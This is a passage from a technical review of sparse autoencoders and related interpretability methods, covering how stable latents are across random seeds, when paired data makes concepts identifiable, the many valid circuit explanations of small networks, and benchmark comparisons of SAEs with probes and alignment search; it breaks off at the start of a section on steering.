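### Latents that depend on the random seed

If the network has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two training runs should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same activations of Pythia 160M in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other, and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

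Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. The threshold for a match is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of 46°. In the toy example, the combination "film, praise" is only 18° from the "film" direction, so the two would count as the same latent.

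Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE might never have learned of the first latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

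Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the network and width differed and the matching used only decoder directions.

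About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often, and 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents also affected reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

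The unstable latents differ individually from run to run, but together they occupy a similar subspace each time. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same map using north and east, or north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Latents for the 80 features reappeared almost every time, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

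More training helps only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the latents were still unstable. The type of SAE makes a larger difference:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

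A shared random seed can also make SAEs look more alike than they are. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed. Another study had matched latents between neighbouring layers in this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

#### The case for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure whether independent runs find the same features, and should design SAEs so that they do. If every run produces a new dictionary, nobody can replicate a finding about a particular latent, and researchers have to name the latents again each time. Consistency also matters if an SAE's training data are private, because outsiders can't check the descriptions against the data.

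Their measure matches the latents of two SAEs one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. On artificial data with 16 features, a TopK SAE recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, versus 0.63 for a standard SAE. In these experiments, agreement between runs correlated with agreement with the true directions, which supports using agreement between runs as a substitute when the true directions are unknown. On language model activations, agreement between runs was 0.80 for TopK SAEs, and latents that matched closely also tended to have similar descriptions.

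This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose than it seems to, because an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared. The average would also be 0.80 if 60% of pairs were identical and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real networks, since Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found ReLU SAEs to be more consistent on real activations. A researcher who chose an SAE from the table above by consistency alone would pick ReLU, which has the worst reconstruction.

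Gerasimov and colleagues show that stability and accurate reconstruction need not conflict. They collected latents from many SAE training runs, used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE, and trained it briefly. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well, though the method required training several SAEs first.

Consistency across training runs can also reveal a failure that automatic naming misses. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had high interpretability scores, but few of them reappeared from one run to the next.

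However, an SAE can learn the same latents from every seed and still miss the concepts a researcher cares about. In the toy example with an L1 penalty and four latents, combinations of sentiment and topic have a lower loss than separate directions for each. If training always found the dictionary with the lowest loss, every seed would produce the same four combinations, and no latent would represent sentiment by itself.

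## When labels or pairs determine a unique answer

Even with enough data, a method is guaranteed to find the concepts a researcher has in mind only if the problem is identifiable. A problem is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one answer, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering or rescaling the latents. Many of the relevant theorems come from research on disentangled representations, in which each coordinate depends on only one of the factors that generated the data, such as the colour or position of an object in an image.

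### Why single examples are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can learn such representations from unlabelled examples unless it makes further assumptions. The reason is easiest to see with normally distributed factors. Suppose sentiment s and topic t are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the activation is s·(1, 0) + t·(0, 3). Now define two mixtures:

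u = (t + s)/√2 and v = (t − s)/√2

This rotates the factors by 45°. The mixtures are also normally distributed, independent, and have mean 0 and variance 1. Written in terms of them, the activation is

u·(0.71, 2.12) + v·(−0.71, 2.12)

Both formulas give exactly the same distribution of activations, so a method that uses only activations can't determine whether the factors are sentiment and topic or "film, praise" and "film, complaint". *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this holds even with unlimited data, which would be enough for a simple supervised method to converge on the right answer.

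With other distributions, a plain rotation is detectable. For instance, two uniform factors fill a square, and rotating it gives a diamond. But a non-linear function can mix the factors undetectably. It converts each factor's percentile to the corresponding value of a normal distribution, rotates these values, and converts them back. Factors at their 90th and 50th percentiles become 1.28 and 0, then 0.91 and −0.91 after the rotation, and end up at the 82nd and 18th percentiles. The new factors are again independent and uniform, although each depends on both of the old ones.

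The theorem assumes two or more independent, continuous factors and allows any function to turn them into data. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. If the function is linear and the factors are independent but not normally distributed, an older method called independent component analysis can recover them. In the earlier toy example, s and t are each +1 or −1. If u is √2, then s and t are both +1 and v must be 0, so u and v are not independent and cannot be the true factors. This argument requires sentiment and topic to be independent, but in the review collection their correlation is 0.8.

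Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six unsupervised methods. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They allow that unsupervised disentanglement could still work in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit if its assumptions match that structure.

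### What sparsity can settle

SAEs rely on the assumption that only a few latents are active at a time. Classical results on sparse dictionaries give conditions under which this is enough. One of them, incoherence, limits how much the dictionary's directions overlap. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity between any two directions, ignoring signs. If an activation is a combination of k directions and

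k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then no other combination of k or fewer directions gives the same activation. With μ = 0.1, this covers up to five active latents. For three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, μ is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, so it covers only one. With two active latents the answer may indeed be ambiguous, since adding two of these directions gives the same vector as subtracting the remaining one.

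The bound applies when the dictionary is known. Learning the dictionary also requires further conditions, such as examples with varied combinations of latents. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, doubt that language models meet such conditions, because the directions of related concepts, such as truthfulness and harmlessness, may overlap substantially. They also cite a proof that an ordinary SAE encoder, which makes a single pass, cannot always find the sparsest combination even with the correct dictionary.

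The concepts themselves also have to be sparse. In the toy example, the sparsest dictionary has one latent per combination of sentiment and topic, so a uniqueness theorem would guarantee only that the SAE finds these combinations.

### Pairs that share some factors

Locatello, Poole and colleagues showed in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) that pairs of examples can resolve the ambiguity. The examples in a pair share some factors and differ in the others, but no label identifies which factors are shared. Two successive video frames are a natural example, since a robot arm may have moved between them while the background stayed the same.

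Suppose each pair differs in exactly one factor. In one pair, sentiment rises by 2 while topic stays the same, so u changes by 1.41 and v by −1.41. In another, topic rises by 2 while sentiment stays the same, so u and v both change by 1.41. Because both mixtures change in each pair, a researcher who knows that only one factor changes per pair can reject them without knowing whether any given pair differs in sentiment or topic. The rotation was undetectable in single examples because it preserved their distribution, but it changes how many coordinates stay fixed within a pair.

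The theorem assumes that the same number of factors, k, changes in every pair and that the researcher knows k. The factors must be independent and continuous, and the function from factors to data must be smooth and have a smooth inverse. The pairs must also vary enough that, for each factor, two randomly chosen pairs have some chance of sharing only that factor among those they leave unchanged. If two factors always changed together, no pair could separate them. Under these assumptions and with unlimited data, every model that reproduces the distribution of pairs has one coordinate per factor, though the coordinates may be in a different order and each may be a non-linear rescaling of its factor.

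In practice, nobody knows k, so the researchers estimated it for each pair. Their algorithm encodes both images and measures how much each coordinate differs between them. It treats coordinates below the midpoint between the largest and smallest difference as shared and averages them, so the network must rebuild both images using the same value for each shared coordinate. If the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 4.0, the midpoint is 2.05, so only the last coordinate counts as changed.

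On five image datasets, the models trained on pairs consistently beat the unsupervised ones. They remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to select the best unsupervised models but not to select among the pair-trained ones. The method worked better when fewer factors changed within a pair.

Labelling the factor that had changed generally helped when only one had. But when several factors had changed and only one was labelled, the older methods that rely on these labels got worse, because they treated all the other factors as unchanged. Accurate but incomplete labels can therefore be worse than no labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had already analysed when partial information guarantees disentanglement, including labels for some of the factors, pairs that match in a known factor, and pairs ranked by a factor. According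 to Locatello and colleagues, the earlier guarantees for pairs required annotations of what had changed, while theirs requires only the number of factors that changed.

Pairs alone do not guarantee a unique answer. CCS also uses pairs, but any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy its losses. The guarantee here comes from using pairs that keep some factors fixed, together with a model that must account for every change with the right number of coordinates.

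### An SAE trained on differences

Joshi and colleagues applied this idea to language models. Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) receives the difference between two activations instead of a single activation. If each concept has a fixed direction, whatever the two texts share cancels out of the difference. For the descriptions "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", the shape and the object cancel, leaving the judgement, the colour and the material.

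The encoder and decoder are both linear, apart from constant offsets. Training minimises the reconstruction error subject to a limit β on the average number of non-zero latents. Since gradient descent can't handle a count, the researchers limit the sum of absolute values in practice. They prove that the decoder's columns are the true concept directions, up to order and scale, if:

- the network represents concepts linearly;
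- the directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent, so there can be no more such concepts than activation dimensions;
- the differences span all of these directions;
- for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include, between them, changes in every other concept, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously;
- β equals the true average number of changed concepts, and the SSAE has one latent for each concept that varies.

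Perfect reconstruction is possible, so the best solution must achieve it, which leaves only linear mixtures of the true directions. A column that mixes several concepts would still be useless for steering just one of them. Joshi and colleagues then rule out such mixtures by showing that they need more non-zero latents on average than the true directions do, and so exceed β.

In the toy example, the true directions are (1, 0) for sentiment and (0, 3) for topic. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in topic, and a third in both. With the true directions, these pairs need 1, 1 and 2 latents, an average of 1.33. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) also needs one latent for a change in sentiment. But it needs two for a change in topic, because (0, 3) is (1, 3) minus (1, 0), and usually two when both change. Its higher average of 1.67 rules it out.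 If sentiment and topic always changed by equal amounts when both changed, though, one latent along (1, 3) would cover these pairs, and the two dictionaries would tie at 1.33. The requirement of continuous changes excludes such ties. A concept like tense doesn't change continuously, but Joshi and colleagues mention that a weaker, more technical condition is also sufficient.

Unlike the theorem for images, this one doesn't require the concepts to be independent. It also holds when a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as most of the concepts stay fixed within each pair.

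To test whether SSAEs recover known concepts, they used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept, one finds the latent that correlates most strongly with it and then averages these correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Data | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
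| Single words, both concepts may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The large advantage for correlated concepts comes from a dataset in which each pair changes at most one concept, so the pairs separate concepts that are correlated in the individual words. On real text, SSAEs did only slightly to moderately better than the public SAE, and labelled probes did best.

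Joshi and colleagues describe their paper's contribution as theoretical and don't claim that SSAEs are generally better than SAEs. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, so their experiments depart from the theorem by using as many latents as the activation has dimensions. In a separate test, using more latents than concepts lowered the MCC substantially but made steering more accurate, which fits poorly with the claim that steering works because of identifiability.

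They suggest that researchers can pair texts at random, which would require no human information beyond the choice of corpus. But two random texts may differ in thousands of ways, and across a large corpus the varying concepts could easily outnumber the 2,304 dimensions of an activation in Gemma 2 2B, in which case the theorem would not apply. Carefully built pairs make its assumptions more plausible, but building them takes human work.

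### Correlated concepts with known labels

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SSAEs, ordinary SAEs and probes on text whose concepts they controlled. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar that filled sentence templates with suitable words. Each sentence had four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

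They raised the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training data in steps from 0 to 1 by including more positive sentences about science. All concepts were uncorrelated in the test data, so a method that had learned to confuse science with positive sentiment would lose accuracy there.

On both models tested, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, the labelled probes had the highest MCC up to a correlation of 0.9, usually by a wide margin. Their scores stayed level up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. Among the unsupervised methods, SSAEs and TopK SAEs did best, and the SSAEs' scores stayed stable even at a correlation of 1. Results were similar when the researchers correlated past tense with passive voice instead. Public SAEs trained on ordinary text generally did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences, and were much better at recognising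 past tense.

Mueller and colleagues write that the theorem predicts the SSAEs' stability. It does for correlations below 1, because some pairs still differ in only one of the two properties. At a correlation of 1, however, a sentence is positive exactly when it is about science, so both properties change together in every pair. This violates the theorem's requirement of varied pairs, so something else must explain the stability in that case. For example, the SSAEs may have learned latents for particular words, which remain distinct even if the two properties always occur together. The researchers also acknowledge a confound in the comparison. They trained the SSAEs on the final layer, where the theory is best justified, and the other SAEs on a middle layer, where they had done better in pilot tests.

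The pairs were random and not especially sparse. If all labels are equally common and independent, two random sentences differ in 2.4 of the four concepts on average.

#### Clean detection, messy steering

Finer measures showed why the SAEs' MCC fell short of 1. Most latents helped predict only one concept, but each concept was spread over several latents. A probe generally needed about ten of them, after which more latents added little. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one latent might have too little effect on its own concept, but they did not expect it to change others.

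They picked the latent most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in each value's log-odds. They define a latent's selectivity as

(effect on its own value) / (sum of effects on all values of the other concepts)

where all effects count as positive. A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect.

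| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia 70M, mean (best) | Gemma 2 2B, mean (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering moved the intended concept in the right direction, but the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect in every average. Each sum covers seven to nine other values, so the side effect on each value is typically much smaller than the total. With a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to 3.4 times the intended effect, or roughly 0.4 times per value, which is still a lot for anyone who wants to change only the tense. A companion score, which measures how much other concepts' latents affect a given concept,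 averaged between 0.23 and 0.76.

SSAEs were less selective than TopK SAEs on average in all four comparisons, although according to their theorem each direction should change only one concept. It is more likely that some of the theorem's assumptions did not hold than that later layers caused this, because SSAEs work on the final layer, where the probes also measure. The comparisons cover only SAEs, so they don't show whether steering along a probe's direction would have been more selective.

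A latent can detect a concept cleanly and still steer badly because detection uses the encoder and steering uses the decoder. In the toy example, a latent whose encoder uses only the first coordinate tracks sentiment regardless of topic. But if its decoder direction is (1, 1.5), increasing the latent also moves the review towards films. The MCC would not reveal this because it depends only on when the latent is active.

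Another possibility is that the latents that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output, as Arad and colleagues found in 2025. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the latents estimated to influence the final probes most. The effects became much larger, but selectivity fell slightly.

They also checked whether latents interfere with each other. If one latent raises the log-odds of "science" by 3 and another raises them by 1, steering both should raise them by 4 unless the two interact. The sums predicted the combined effects with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. So two latents can change the same concept without interacting. Two mechanisms with non-overlapping circuits or perpendicular directions therefore may not have separate functions.

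Generating the sentences made the labels exact, but the text is much narrower than what SAEs normally process. It has only four simple concepts, each expressed by a limited set of words, so a latent for "brilliant" could be mistaken for one that represents positive sentiment. Natural text also has many correlations, most of them unknown to the researcher. The experiment shows that clean detection doesn't guarantee selective steering, but its results are weak evidence of how often steering will fail in a deployed model.

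### Many perfect explanations of one network

All these results concern directions. An explanation of a whole computation must also specify which algorithm the network runs and which parts carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests leave only one such explanation. They trained very small networks so that they could list every candidate explanation.

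Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms can compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "a but not b" and "b but not a" separately. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and negation nested up to three deep.

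Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then searched for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. One neuron can fit several readings. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2, so it acts as an OR gate with a cut-off at 0.5 and as an AND gate with a cut-off at 1.5.

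They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that implement it, as distributed alignment search does. They tested only two algorithms on this network. Both matched it with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 different ways to assign their variables to neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This might mean that large models, which must use the same neurons for many tasks, have fewer explanations than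 we would expect from their size. But a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of this variety is probably superficial. Adding an irrelevant connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may overlap heavily. Measuring a circuit's accuracy in isolation is also a weak test, since the circuit can compute XOR by itself even if the intact network relies on other neurons. The two algorithms that passed the stricter test of swapping values are stronger evidence that the variety is real.

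Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues present the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network, and they cite the dispute over dormant pathways as a case where the two sides had different goals. Physicists also use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

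Choosing the simplest explanation is one way to seek a single answer, but several explanations still remained in these experiments. It would also mean rejecting a completely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues consider it more promising to require that an explanation cover all of the network's states, with a justification for anything left out, or that it pass several independent kinds of test. They also allow that the problem may have no unique solution. The theorems for pairs suggest why, since they prove uniqueness only under strong assumptions about the data and the network, such as linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that when alignment maps need not be linear, almost any algorithm can be made to fit.

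The pragmatic view is most convincing where tests can cover everything of interest. XOR has only four noise-free inputs, so all perfect explanations of an XOR network predict the same outputs and differ only on matters such as the effect of removing a particular neuron. But researchers can test a language model on only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, so two explanations that pass every test may make different predictions about the next prompt, as "detects praise" and "detects films" do for a scathing film review.

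## Comparisons on concepts known in advance

It is hard to check whether a language model meets the assumptions of a uniqueness theorem, so researchers have also compared methods directly on concepts they chose beforehand, such as the position of a chess piece or the continent a city is in. Methods that learn from labels or from a causal hypothesis have outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in most of these comparisons. The gap depends on the data used to train the SAE, how researchers picked latents from it, and how good the competing method was.

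### Chess positions

A network that predicts the next move in a chess game has to keep track of the board, and a researcher can work out from the earlier moves where every piece stands. In a 2024 study reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues used such a network to test SAEs. One measure, coverage, is how well single latents detect each property of the board. For another, board reconstruction, they used labels to pick latents that were at least 95% precise on training games, then predicted the board in new games from whichever of these were active.

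| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs learned a good deal about the board without labels. But the probes show that the activations contained nearly all of the information about the board, so the SAEs lost some of it.

Shortcuts can inflate the scores of both methods. In an early layer, where probes find little information about the board, SAEs scored 0.52 on board reconstruction when the test included pieces on their starting squares, but only 0.01 when it left them out. Probes on an untrained network scored 0.89 on predicting castling rights, because these rights correlate with the number of moves played. A low SAE score can also have causes other than the SAE itself. On 6 of 15 strategic concepts, even the probes scored below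 0.95, and the SAEs did worst on the same concepts.

### A supervised dictionary for one task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with a dictionary that they built from labels. They used GPT-2 Small and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Each sentence has three attributes: the right answer (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. The supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute, for example

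u(answer = Mary) = mean activation when the answer is Mary − mean activation over all sentences

Researchers rebuild an activation by adding the vectors for its three attributes to the overall mean. Suppose the mean activation is (2, 1) over all sentences, (5, 1) when the answer is Mary and (2, 4) when it is Anna. Subtracting the overall mean gives the vectors (3, 0) for Mary and (0, 3) for Anna, so adding (−3, 3) to an activation changes the answer from Mary to Anna. Like any difference in means, these vectors can reflect confounds, but researchers who generate the sentences themselves can prevent this.

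An edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same word as it does after patching in the activation from a real sentence with the new attribute. With an SAE, Makelov and colleagues made each edit by removing one latent and adding another. This rule alone would not show that the SAE separates the attributes. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of names and order, and exchanging that latent would overwrite all three attributes at once. They therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed. If latent i contributes the vector cᵢ to a reconstruction whose total, apart from the constant offset, is r, its weight is

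(cᵢ·r)/(r·r)

For contributions of (3, 0) and (0, 1), r is (3, 1) and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

SAEs with the original L1 penalty were much worse at such edits than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs were competitive with it, as were gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Freezing an SAE's decoder at its random starting values made control much worse. This test therefore detects learning that some of the scores in Korznikov and colleagues' study barely reflected.

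The successful SAEs had several advantages, however. Makelov and colleagues trained them on sentences from this one task. The TopK SAEs had three active latents per activation, the same as the number of attributes. For each edit, they chose either the latents that brought the activation closest to the one from the real counterfactual sentence or those that best matched the labels. The SAEs did better with the first method, which uses contrast pairs. SAEs with an L1 penalty trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task, and their reconstructions preserved less of the information GPT-2 needs to choose the name.

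### Swapping one attribute of a city

Mueller and colleagues compared distributed alignment search (DAS) with public SAEs on larger models in MIB, the benchmark that the example of the carried one comes from. Some of their data comes from RAVEL, a benchmark of prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of". As in causal editing, a swap should change one attribute of a city and leave the others alone. Half of the tests are about an attribute that should not change, so an intervention that did nothing would be right about half the time.

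DAS learns new directions for each variable. For the other methods, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask that selects from a fixed set: the activation's individual coordinates, its principal components or an SAE's latents. A final baseline swaps the whole activation. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The rows on science questions concern which of four multiple-choice answers is right.

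| Variable and model | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent, Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City's country, Gemma 2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City's language, Gemma 2 2B | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Science questions, position of the answer, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
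| Science questions, the answer itself, Llama 3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Carried one in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the best average for every variable in the benchmark except the carry variable in Gemma 2, where all methods were at chance. In the task with Mary and John, its advantage over a mask on coordinates was sometimes tiny. For the position of the repeated name, for example, DAS had a mean squared error of 2.20 and the mask had 2.22. SAEs were not tested on this task.

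SAE latents had a lower average than the activation's own coordinates in all 16 comparisons that included both, though in three of them the SAE's best layer was one point better. SAE latents were slightly ahead of principal components on all the city attributes, so the numbers don't quite support Mueller and colleagues' statement that, with one exception, SAE latents did worst of all the methods apart from swapping the whole activation. It is safer to conclude that using an SAE was no better than using the activation's own coordinates.

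Swapping the whole activation works perfectly for the answer itself in the best layer, presumably because the activation there already contains the answer and the swap doesn't have to preserve anything else. Variables that require a method to change one thing without changing another are more informative, and DAS scored best on the position of the answer in both models. No method did well on addition, perhaps because the models have no variable for the carried 1 or represent it non-linearly.

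DAS leads partly because it adjusts its directions to maximise the same score that the benchmark reports, and Mueller and colleagues call its win unsurprising. The masks are also trained on that score, but they can only keep or drop existing options. SAE latents are supposed to be better options than coordinates, and this is the claim the benchmark tests most fairly. However, it tests only general-purpose SAEs, which were also the weak kind in Makelov and colleagues' experiments.

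### Classifying text with few or faulty labels

If each latent represents one concept, a probe that uses a few latents should need fewer labels than a probe on thousands of raw coordinates. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, using public SAEs with up to a million latents. The 113 yes-or-no tasks included whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, the sparse probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

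Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. Where they could, they imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. Choosing the best SAE probe by its test score would have favored probes that scored well by chance. They then compared the test AUROC with and without SAE probes among the options.

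| Condition | What they varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No improvement over logistic regression |
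| Shifted test data | 8 tasks with translated or altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

In one of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The latent was less active on translations of the phrase than on the English original, and inactive on the French one. The English training examples gave no reason to prefer a latent for the concept over one for the English words.

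On a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE latent and a logistic regression trained on the original labels agreed about equally often with a majority vote of three language models. The vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the vote much more often than the logistic regression did, which seemed at first to show that wrong labels favour SAEs. But a classifier that follows the labels less closely will tend to do better wherever they are wrong, and since the two methods were about equal overall, the latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

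#### Reading one token or all of them

An earlier Anthropic study, Bricken and colleagues (2024), found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues normally used only the last token. For comparison, the study also used the highest value of each raw coordinate. This was unfair to the raw coordinates, because a high value of a latent is supposed to mean that its concept occurs somewhere in the text, while a high value of a single coordinate usually has no particular meaning.

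Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a better probe on the raw activations. It learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ wₜ(xₜ·v)

where xₜ is the activation at token t and the weights wₜ, which add up to 1, are larger for tokens with a high xₜ·q. The probe can thus learn which tokens to read. SAE probes on the last token had beaten the ordinary classifiers on 2.2% of tasks. With the highest activations from the whole text, they won on 19.6%, but adding the new probe to the competition reduced this to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper mentions 60, so they rest on only a few cases. Most of the apparent benefit of the SAE seems to have come from reading more tokens.

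The same issue affects a more favourable result from OpenAI. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used GPT-4o's activations to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive sentiment in film reviews. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents. Probes on the highest activations of 1,000 latents generally outperformed ordinary probes on the last token, except for sentiment when there were few examples. But the comparison did not include a probe that learns which tokens to read, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the SAE.

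Tillman and Mossing found an easier way to reduce the number of labels needed. They added a question to the end of the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trained an ordinary probe on the activation at the last token. This prompted probe did best when labels were scarce and was about as good as the SAE probe when they were plentiful. Combining the two did not substantially improve results. A person still has to describe the concept, but one sentence replaces many of the labeled examples. The method requires an additional run of the model for every text.

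The prompted probe also did better on new kinds of text. The researchers tested moderation probes on languages and message formats absent from training. At equal accuracy on familiar text, SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes on the new text in two of four cases, while prompted probes never did. Tillman and Mossing cite a 2025 Google DeepMind report that likewise found little or no benefit from SAEs unless the probe pooled latents over tokens, and found that SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar data.

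The comparison also included an unsupervised method, which finds the first principal component of the differences between prompted activations. With few examples, it sometimes matched the labelled probes, but it never beat asking the model for a yes or no. With many labelled examples, the probes beat both the unsupervised method and asking the model, most clearly at detecting wrong answers.

Better SAEs might still change these results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing accuracy, but it was not statistically significant. They also concede that even a perfect dictionary of the model's features might help only a little, because ordinary probes already work well.

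### Steering and the choice of latents

In 2025, AxBench reached a similar verdict about steering. Its score is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for fluency (f), for following the instruction (i) and for including the concept (c), each from 0 to 2:

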